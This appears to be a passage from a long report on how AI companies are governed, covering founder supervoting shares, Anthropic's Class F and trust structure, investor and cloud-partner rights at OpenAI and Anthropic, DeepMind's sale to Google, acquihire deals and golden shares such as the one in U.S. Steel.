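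All three bodies of evidence measure value to stockholders, which could be high even if an AI company's founder ignored warnings about a model, and could suffer because he took them seriously. The findings on pay and acquisitions are more useful here than those on share prices, because they suggest how people behave when nobody can dismiss them.

### The case for an expiry date

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's special votes should expire. They accept that the founder of a young company may know better than the market. But industries change, founders age, and sometimes heirs take over. The benefit of the founder's control therefore tends to shrink, while its costs grow as the founder's stake falls.

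Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders rarely give up control when it stops being useful to the company. Suppose that equal votes would make a $100 billion company worth $5 billion more. A founder with 10% of the stock would gain $500 million but lose her private benefits of control. If she values those benefits at more than $500 million, she will keep her votes, and the other stockholders will miss out on $4.5 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose a sunset that would end the founder's extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless stockholders unconnected with her vote to extend it.

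Defenders of founder control argue that research can take longer to produce returns than investors will wait, that a founder who expects to lose power on a known date may also start acting for the short term, and that investors knew the terms when they bought. Meta's growth partly supports their case. Its revenue rose by 22% in 2025, long after the age at which the average dual-class company had lost its advantage. Allowing stockholders to vote to extend the founder's control is a reasonable response to these concerns, because satisfied stockholders can keep a founder who still deserves their confidence. But it does little for people outside the company, who have no vote on the extension.

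A sunset set by date also suits AI companies poorly, because the decisions that matter most may come much earlier. If SpaceX had adopted a ten-year sunset at its listing, Musk's special votes would have lasted until 2036. Musk's co-founders at OpenAI had asked for a limit of two or three years. A sunset could instead depend on an event, such as a model reaching a stated level of capability, but someone independent of the founder would have to decide when that had happened.

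A sunset, whatever triggers it, gives control to the other stockholders, who may not care about safety. If every Meta share carried one vote, Zuckerberg would still have about 13.5% of the votes, more than twice as many as the asset manager BlackRock, the largest outside holder in the Meta filing. But he would need the support of fund managers, most of whom would judge him on returns.

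## One controlling vote shared by seven founders

Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company, in nearly equal parts, but a single share called Class F gives them 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The share has no claim on profits. It belongs to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that the seven own together, and no founder can direct its vote alone. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, by contrast, each control a company through large personal holdings of ten-vote shares.

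### How one share keeps 50.1% of the votes

A share with a fixed number of votes would count for less each time Anthropic issued stock, so the number of votes on Class F changes. Suppose the Class A shares, which are the ordinary voting stock, carry A votes in total and Class F carries F votes. Then

F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A

The LLC always has about 1.004 votes for each vote that Class A holders have. When its stock-market listing closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. About 1.132 billion of Class F's votes exist only to outweigh those shares. If Anthropic sells another billion new Class A shares, Class F will gain slightly more than a billion votes the same day.

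The founders' own Class A shares add to this majority. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, Class F has 50.1% of the total voting power by itself, and every Class A share has one vote, whoever owns it. The founders' Class A votes therefore count within the other 49.9%. By Lichtenberg's figures, they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in October 2026, out of roughly 17 billion shares of all kinds. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company in nonvoting shares, according to Zinner. So the founders probably have around a seventh of the Class A votes, which brings their total to about 57% of the voting power.

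The founders don't need the extra seven points to win an ordinary vote. The extra votes would help if a decision required a larger majority, and they matter more when the founders disagree with each other.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. That would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. Founders who relied on the usual method, shares with extra votes, would need more than 49 votes per share to get a majority from 2% of a company's voting stock. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over Class F.

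### How seven people cast one vote

A majority of the continuing founders decides how the LLC votes. If they don't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A votes, 6 billion for a proposal and 4 billion against. If four founders oppose it, the LLC adds 10.04 billion votes against, and the proposal fails with 30% support. If the founders cannot agree, Class F's votes divide in the same 60 to 40 ratio, so the Class A vote decides the outcome and the proposal passes.

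When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side must have at least four votes. They can deadlock only if someone abstains, there are more than two options, or the number of founders is even. The table covers the case where nobody replaces a founder who leaves. Its last column is for the case where Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, both stay and vote together.

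| Founders in the LLC | Needed to direct Class F | Can a yes-or-no vote tie? | Others the Amodeis need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 2 | No | None |
| Fewer than 3 for 90 days | Class F ends | | |

If four of the seven founders left, the number of people needed to control the LLC's 50.1% would therefore fall from four to two. Those two could outvote all other stockholders on general matters, and they could be the Amodei siblings if both had stayed.

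The first departure would also give outside investors a chance to decide disputes among the founders. If the six remaining founders split evenly, three who expected most Class A holders to side with them could refuse to agree with the other three and let the Class A vote settle the question. The founders' own Class A shares would then count like anyone else's. Dario Amodei has a small advantage in such a vote because he also controls the votes of Anthropic shares that belong to two charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the documents filed with the prospectus include two proxies giving him those votes, which the charities cannot revoke.

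Succession could slow the decline in the number of people who share the vote. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the filing lets each founder name successors confidentially and in ranked order, so someone the public cannot identify in advance may inherit part of the controlling vote. Lichtenberg describes the 90-day rule as a count of the original seven, which suggests that successors could not keep Class F in existence after five founders had gone. If successors did count, Class F could outlast all seven founders.

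Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company called him a co-founder as recently as October 14, 2026. Twelve days later, a footnote in the filing stated that he was not a member of the LLC and would have no part in its vote. Dina reports that Anthropic said it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder. An eighth member would have made 4–4 ties possible, though Anthropic has not given that as its reason for leaving him out.

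### What Class F decides

Class F controls the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own special share class, Class T. Popular AI warns against treating the two powers as parts of one vote, because Class F carries no vote on the trust's seats and Class T carries none on general matters. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can freely fill only three, the same number as the founders.

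Mergers and charter amendments also need the board's approval, so Class F works mostly as a veto on them. Four founders can defeat a sale that the board wants, but they cannot sell Anthropic if the trust's four directors refuse to propose it. Those directors, in turn, need the founders' support to complete a sale.

The board decides whether to release a model, sets the safety budget and can dismiss the chief executive, and the LLC has no vote on the board. The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected. Zuckerberg could replace a board that dismissed him, but Anthropic's founders could replace only the three directors they elect. They would need the employees' help to overrule the trust and remove the other four.

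Four of the seven founders could also vote Amodei off the board when his seat came up for election. To replace him as chief executive, the three directors they elected would then need only one of the trust's directors to join them.

Because of Class F, Anthropic describes itself in its filing as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. Anthropic may never use this exemption, and has little need to while the trust picks outsiders, but buyers of Class A stock cannot rely on Nasdaq to require an independent board.

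### Palantir's founder share

When Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the plan, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared it to the arrangement at Palantir, a data-analysis company that went public in 2020. Palantir also has a Class F, whose number of votes changes as needed. Founders Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel decide by majority how to cast those votes.

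The two companies count the founders' other stock differently. Palantir's Class F stock adds to the votes on its founders' pooled shares until the total reaches 49.999999%. If the pooled shares carry 20% of the votes, Class F supplies almost 30%, and if the founders sell until they have 5%, it supplies almost 45%. The founders therefore lose no votes by selling stock, as long as they keep a minimum holding. If Anthropic's founders sold stock, their total would fall from about 57% towards 50.1%, but never below it.

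Palantir's founders have 49.999999% of the votes. Falling just short of half rarely matters, because some stockholders don't vote. If a tenth of the other votes aren't cast, the founders have 52.6% of those that are. A merger needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so Palantir's founders, unlike Anthropic's, need a little outside support to approve one. That support is unlikely to be hard to find.

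Anthropic adopted Palantir's method of fixing the founders' share of the votes. Two people are enough to direct that share at Palantir, while Anthropic currently requires four. Palantir's arrangement lasts as long as its founders hold enough stock, while Anthropic's depends on how many founders remain. The larger difference is that Palantir has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so its founders' votes count in the election of every director, while the fixed share at Anthropic applies to fewer than half of them.

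### Whether seven founders can check one another

The strongest argument for Class F is that it prevents the one-person control that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused to give Musk at OpenAI in 2017. Any Anthropic founder who wants to use the controlling vote must persuade three others. A hostile buyer would have to persuade four founders and a majority of the board, and money might not persuade the founders. After giving away 80% of their stock, each founder would still have shares worth about $4 billion at the listing price. A bid 30% above that price would bring each of them another $1.2 billion, which is perhaps not life-changing for someone who already has $4 billion.

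The founders' finances are also unusually equal. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the seven under a pay parity policy. No founder can outvote the others inside the LLC by owning more stock, and none has an obvious financial reason to defer to another.

The founders receive equal pay, but they are not equally powerful. Dario Amodei runs the company where the others work, and his sister Daniela is its president and chairs its board. If the two always voted together and the other five founders each decided by tossing a coin, the pair would be on the winning side 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a founder voting alone. If only five founders remained, including the pair, their figure would rise to 88%. Real founders don't toss coins, and siblings can disagree, but the calculation shows how much influence a small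 bloc can have in a small group.

The other founders' loyalties probably matter more than the Amodeis' relationship. All seven left OpenAI, started a company together and pledged to give away most of their wealth. People with so much in common may see a dangerous decision the same way, and then even a unanimous vote is little safer than one person's choice. The shared vote works best as a check on a founder whose aims have drifted from the group's, and does much less if the whole group comes to believe that Anthropic must release a risky model before a competitor does.

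The conditions for staying in the group matter for the same reason. If a founder who lost their job also lost their place in the LLC, a chief executive with the power to fire people could change the majority by firing an opponent. At least outsiders can now examine the rules. Rijo lists the founders' agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed on October 26, along with the previously private trust agreement.

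Investors object more simply that the founders had no such majority between 2021 and 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan as the first to give Anthropic's leaders extra votes. The filing's justification, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people today, but the share could last for decades, and stockholders have no regular vote on whether to renew it.

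Anthropic was not desperate for money when it made the change, so the timing is less odd than it looks under Oliver Hart's theory, which suggests that founders bargain best before they need large sums. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Investors who refused the founders' terms would have risked delaying a listing that they wanted too. Palantir's founders also had to wait. Its *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* dates the company to May 2003, 17 years before it listed. Both cases fit Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg's finding that investors give up control rights when a company does very well.

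## What large investors and buyers obtained

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, but have fewer formal powers over them than many venture funds get for a few million. They negotiated instead for profits, access to the technology and long contracts to supply computing power. Google, by contrast, gained full control of DeepMind by buying it in 2014. Since 2024, some buyers have paid for a laboratory's staff and technology without buying its shares or votes.

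### The ordinary venture bargain

A venture fund normally buys preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. Suppose the fund at Tern Labs paid $20 million for its 55%, and a buyer later offers $25 million for the whole company. With ordinary shares, the fund would receive $13.75 million. With preferred shares, it gets its $20 million back first, which leaves $5 million for Ana and the staff. If the price is above about $36 million, the fund gets more by converting to ordinary shares and taking 55%.

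The fund also asks for board seats and protective provisions. These provisions typically require the company to get the fund's consent before it sells itself, issues shares that rank ahead of the fund's, pays a dividend or enlarges the board.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) covers the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Investors typically had a claim to about half of a company's value and founders to about 30%. The contracts set votes and board seats separately from ownership, and both could change with the company's results. The table shows how often each side held a majority.

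| | Investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats at the time of the deal | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Board seats if the company does badly | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Votes if managers meet their targets and stay | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Votes if they do not | 69% | 12% | 19% |

Founders gained more control if their company succeeded. In 95% of the financings, the investors' shares converted to ordinary stock once the company went public at a high enough price, which ended their special board seats and vetoes. The median threshold was three times the price the investors had paid. In about 15% of the financings, investors also held back part of the money until the company met a target or took an agreed step.

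The 14 firms all had a relationship with Kaplan and Strömberg, and the median round raised $4.5 million, so the study is a better guide to ordinary start-ups than to companies that raise billions at a time.

Anthropic's early investors got terms close to the usual ones. They elected one director, and loops found that issuing certain shares without that director's approval, for example under a new employee option plan, triggered clauses protecting investors from dilution. The board could still issue the shares, but the clauses made doing so more expensive. The investors lost their seat when Anthropic went public, as they would have under most of the contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied.

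### Microsoft at OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to press reports cited in the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In return, it received a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, or about seven times the investment. According to press accounts of the 2023 deal, Microsoft would receive 75% of the profits until it had its money back and 49% after that, up to the cap. Microsoft had no vote on who sat on the charity's board.

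Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up that place in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The FTC staff also note that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023.

The technology licence was worth much more to Microsoft than having a board observer, because a company that can carry on alone has less need of votes. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the people, computers and data to do it.

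Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the board of OpenAI's charity decided when OpenAI had reached it. The board could therefore have denied OpenAI's largest investor access to the most valuable models. It is uncertain how freely the board could have done so, because The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately tied the definition of AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit.

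Microsoft had also been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity instead, which let OpenAI use other providers if Microsoft declined to supply it. The two companies rewrote the rest of their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026.

| Term | Before 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
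|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Capped share | About 27% of the stock, uncapped | Still a stockholder |
| Licence | No rights to AGI | Models and products until 2032, including AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | No longer affects payments to Microsoft |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
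| Computing | Microsoft the exclusive provider | Others allowed, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services | OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud |

Microsoft gained most from the first two rows. It valued its new stock at about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion it could have collected under the reported cap. The capped profits would have been cash and the stock's value is only on paper, but it can keep rising, unlike the old claim. The stock also carries a vote on removing directors.

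Before October 2025, the directors of OpenAI's charity could in principle have declared AGI and kept it from Microsoft, a power they had over no other investor. They have lost that power, because Microsoft now keeps its licence until 2032 whatever they declare. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, which helps OpenAI as a business by leaving it much freer to choose its suppliers and customers.

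### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a change to the company's structure, but obtained no published veto. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion first and $30 billion at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion. Investors in OpenAI's previous round, in October 2024, could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years.

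These terms work like the staged payments in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, where 11% of the financings made some right or payment depend on an action by the company. SoftBank made $20 billion depend on a single decision about who would own what. The charity's directors were free to refuse, but OpenAI was planning data centres it could not pay for from its own revenue. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, warns that investors can use staged funding to push a company to make safety a lower priority.

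SoftBank's condition did less damage to the charity than it might have. When SoftBank signed, OpenAI still planned to end the charity's control. Five weeks later OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and SoftBank still paid the rest of its investment in December. It apparently cared more about getting uncapped ordinary stock than about who elected the board.

The deadline probably helped Microsoft more. OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree to exchange its capped claim for stock, and each month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion, which resembles Hart's hold-up problem. The two state attorneys general had the same advantage, since OpenAI also needed them not to sue.

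Amazon used staged payments too. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The first $8 billion went into convertible notes, loans that later turn into shares, and the other $10 billion bought nonvoting preferred stock. By the spring of 2026, the original $8 billion was worth about $74 billion on paper, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon made this gain without voting on anything. Google had no votes either. Court documents described in the press in March 2025 showed that it also had no board seat or observer and could not own more than 15% of Anthropic.

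Amazon and Google now hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which is unrelated to OpenAI's share of the same name. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Class N has the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public. According to Anthropic's filing, it carries no votes except where the law requires them, and it generally converts to Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

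The conversion rule lets Amazon sell at the full market price, because the buyer gets ordinary voting stock. But Amazon cannot vote the shares while it owns them or create votes by moving them to a subsidiary. If it sold its whole 14.6% to outside investors, they would hold about 17% of the Class A votes. All the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyers would have around 8% of it. The founders would still have 50.1%, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

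Class N holders keep the class vote that Delaware law gives them on charter amendments that would specifically harm their shares. Amazon and Google probably own most of the class, so they could likely block an amendment that took away their right to convert. They could not use that vote to stop a model release or a change of chief executive.

At the listing in November 2026, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of Class N stock to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Microsoft therefore owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google's $10 billion purchase would have taken it over an agreed ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

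Anthropic's obligations to these investors are much larger than their investments. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, about six times what Amazon had invested by June. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 under its contracts, nearly all of which are for computing and infrastructure. If the trust's directors held back an important model for six months, roughly $35 billion of those payments would come due during the delay.

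Some of the financing also comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, although Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Broadcom promised up to $42 billion in loans, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's chips. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during a "breach period", and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing, a $1 billion note would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one.

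A revenue target rewards Anthropic for selling more, whatever its trustees think about the pace. It is weaker than a veto, because Anthropic can turn the money down, and by late 2026 it had plenty of other money. Zinner also cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### What contracts gave the cloud companies

The fullest official account of such rights is the FTC staff report of January 2025. The commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships and received material up to September 2024. Staff removed or disguised confidential details, so the report often describes a term in "at least one" partnership without saying which. The report takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

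At least one cloud company could consult with its partner laboratory's leaders and received advance notice of important decisions. At least one contract also effectively stopped a laboratory from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Such a clause could prevent a laboratory from taking the precaution of releasing a risky model first on its own platform, where it can watch for misuse.

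The cloud companies also learned about their partners' businesses and technology. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a respondent called such employees the main way of passing on technical knowledge. Another cloud company planned to train its own models on outputs of its partner's models. An internal document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model could compete.

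For an investor that builds rival models, a contractual right to information can be more useful than a board seat. A director would owe the laboratory a duty of loyalty and could not use the information to help a competitor, while the investor is bound mainly by the limits in its contract.

Laboratories had to spend much of the money cloud companies invested in them on those companies' computers, which FTC staff call circular spending. One cloud company said it risked little because it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner failed. Cloud companies also sell the laboratories' models, and their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. In its filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

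None of these terms lets a cloud company choose directors, so they do not amount to capture, but many make it expensive for a board to slow the company down or change suppliers. The FTC staff saw contracts that predate the 2025 and 2026 agreements, so the current terms may be stricter or looser.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked that Google not use their technology for weapons and that an ethics board oversee how Google used it.

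Google never published the ethics board's membership. The board reportedly met in 2015 at SpaceX headquarters, with Musk among its members, and did little or nothing after that. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later, partly out of distrust of Google.

DeepMind's founders then tried to regain some of the independence they had given up in the sale. Google's 2015 reorganisation under a new parent company, Alphabet, seemed to offer an opening. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that one of the founders' proposals was the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2017 they told staff they planned to separate from Google. Years of talks failed to win DeepMind its autonomy, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over.

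Google had little reason to agree. It owned all the shares, so it could appoint DeepMind's directors and held all of what Hart calls residual rights, meaning the power to decide anything the sale agreement had left open. DeepMind also needed Google's money, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but they had no shares to vote and no other source of computing power on the same scale.

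The two protections were also hard to enforce. Google had promised both to DeepMind's sellers, who had since become its employees. No outsider clearly had a right to sue if the ethics board stopped meeting. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In February 2025 it revised its published AI principles to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

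Google DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders control it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who started Google, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Together they can replace the board, which oversees the managers who decide what happens to DeepMind's models.

DeepMind's founders probably made a mistake by not securing a veto over certain uses in early 2014, when they still owned something that Google wanted and other companies might have bought. By 2017 they had already sold it and had nothing else to bargain with. In 2014 they could have insisted on attaching the veto to a special-class share held by someone who did not work for Google, though Google might have refused or paid less.

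### Buying the staff and the technology without the company

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models and partly so that Inflection would not sue over the hiring. Inflection reportedly used the money to repay its investors what they had put in, plus a modest profit.

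Inflection kept its shares, charter and board, and changed its business to selling AI services to companies. Microsoft obtained its people and a copy of its technology without buying any new shares. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and another with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025 for about $2.4 billion. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in non-voting stock and hired its chief executive.

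Most safeguards in a charter apply to sales, mergers and votes, so a deal to license a company's models and hire its staff can avoid them. Suppose a large company offers Tern Labs $650 million for a licence to its models and offers Ana and her researchers jobs. Tern's three trust directors can outvote her on the licence, but they cannot stop her from resigning. The fund's veto covers a sale, and standard venture contracts often extend such vetoes to an exclusive licence of most of the company's assets. A non-exclusive licence leaves Tern free to use and sell its own technology, so the veto may not apply.

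| Safeguard | Does it reach the licence? | Does it reach the departures? |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Yes | No |
| Stockholder vote on a merger or sale | Probably not, if the licence is non-exclusive | No |
| Investors' veto over a sale | Only if the clause also covers non-exclusive licences | No |
| Guardian's right to notice before a model transfer | Yes, if the buyer receives the model | No |
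| Founder's supervoting shares | Only through the choice of directors | No |
| Shares that vest over time | No | Partly, because people who leave early lose shares |
| Non-compete clauses | No | Sometimes, but rarely in California |
| Merger law | Yes | Yes, when the staff and licence move together |

Supervoting shares are especially little use against a buyer who hires people away, because the founder who holds the shares is often the person the buyer wants. Anthropic's Class F shares have the same weakness, since they let four founders block a merger but no vote could bring those founders back if they took jobs elsewhere.

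Venture funds have long guarded against founders leaving. Kaplan and Strömberg found non-compete clauses in about 70% of the financings they studied, and in 41% the founders earned their shares gradually and lost the unearned ones if they left. But a rich buyer can compensate a founder for the lost shares, and California, where most American AI laboratories are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses.

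Merger law can apply to these deals. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to part of a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor to matter. A competition authority asks whether customers will have enough choice, so it would have no reason to object if a laboratory's safety commitments did not move with its staff.

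The OpenAI Foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but it is unclear whether a non-exclusive licence would count as such a sale. Anthropic's charter before the listing was better suited to this problem, because the advance notice that loops describes covered the transfer of a capable model as well as a sale of the company. The trust's directors therefore had a chance to vote against a licence.

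A board's power to refuse to license the company's models is therefore the most useful safeguard. Staff who leave cannot lawfully take the weights or the training code, and the computing contracts stay with the company. A buyer might not mind doing without these when it hires from a laboratory of 70 people with a modest model. If it hired from Anthropic or OpenAI, it would have to rebuild models and secure computing power that cost many billions of dollars, unless the directors agreed to license the models or had resigned to join the buyer.

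## Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder veto a list of named decisions, whatever the directors and other shareholders want. An outsider with one could block a decision the board had approved, such as licensing the company's models. Governments have used golden shares since the 1980s to keep a say in companies they sold, and in 2025 the American government took one in U.S. Steel. No government appears to hold one in a leading American AI developer. Holders have seldom cast a formal veto. Some have got their way by threatening one, but in several well-known cases holders let a rich buyer take over the company.

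### How one share can stop a company

Suppose Tern Labs issues a single golden share to a charity. The share pays no dividend and has no vote in ordinary elections. Tern's charter lists the decisions that need the charity's written consent and requires the same consent for any change to the list.

The wording of that further clause matters because a company can get rid of a charter provision without amending it, by merging into a shell company whose charter leaves it out. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger of this kind because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". An earlier Delaware decision had denied such a vote under a charter without those words. U.S. Steel's charter of June 2025, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) quotes at length, has almost the same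 phrase. It also makes any act without the required consent void from the start.

A court can undo the sale of a steel mill and return the mill to the seller. If Tern sends its model weights to a buyer without consent, a court can void the contract, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy. A golden share over weights therefore needs a notice period long enough for its holder to reach a court before the transfer.

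### Blocking and appointing

The charity at Tern can only block decisions. If it could appoint directors, they could also deal with problems nobody had thought to list, but they might not vote as the charity hoped. Many special-class shares combine vetoes with the power to appoint directors, and one way to classify them is by the powers the holder would keep if it could no longer choose directors.

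OpenAI's Class N is a golden share by this test. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board, but even without that right it could block a sale of the company, a change of mission or the issue of most new voting shares. Anthropic's Class T is an appointing share. Without the right to elect four of the seven directors, its trustees would have little except notice of certain steps and a say over changes to their own class.

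### Britain's special shares and the European court

Britain's government made the golden share popular in the 1980s, when it was selling state companies to the public. It typically kept one share worth £1, and many of the companies' charters barred anyone else from holding more than 15% of the stock. Britain still has a golden share in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales, also a defence company (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

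British ministers could not be relied on to use their golden shares to block takeovers. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in December 1987, the Treasury threatened to use its golden share to keep BP from controlling the board. It dropped the threat about two months later in return for promises about jobs and investment in Scotland. In 1989 the government waived its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before the share was due to expire, and Ford bought the company.

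The European Court of Justice then limited what governments could do with these shares. In 2002 it ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because the government could refuse consent without stating precise criteria in advance. Investors could not tell what would be allowed, which discouraged them from buying and so restricted the free movement of capital. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting Britain's argument that the share was an ordinary company-law arrangement that any private owner could have made.

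Belgium kept its golden shares in two gas companies. Its minister could oppose only decisions about specified strategic assets, had to act within a fixed time, and had to give reasons that a court could review. The rulings concern states and do not bind a charity with a share in Tern, but anyone drafting a golden share would do well to include Belgium's three limits, because they make it harder for the holder to trade consent for unrelated favours.

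### The American government's share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025. President Biden had prohibited the purchase that January on national security grounds, and President Trump allowed it on condition that the government received a golden share. The share is nontransferable and pays no dividends. By the text in Techdirt, U.S. Steel needs written consent to:

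- amend its charter, change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad;
- reduce or delay promised investments, which come to about $11 billion by 2028;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, except temporarily or in an emergency;
- make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
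- sell steel for less than 85% of a benchmark price, averaged over six months;
- accept most kinds of direct aid from the Japanese government;
- cut base salaries before June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, with some exceptions;
- fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade cases.

Under the last item, U.S. Steel needs consent to "fail to follow" a recommendation, so the veto works as an order. The price rule is almost an order too. If the benchmark averages $800 a ton, U.S. Steel's prices cannot average less than $680, even if lower prices would win more sales.

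While Trump is president, the consent must come from him or someone he names. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* contrasts this with the usual practice of giving such powers to an institution. The share also lets its holder appoint one director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer from the same department, as the director. He can reverse both choices at any time.

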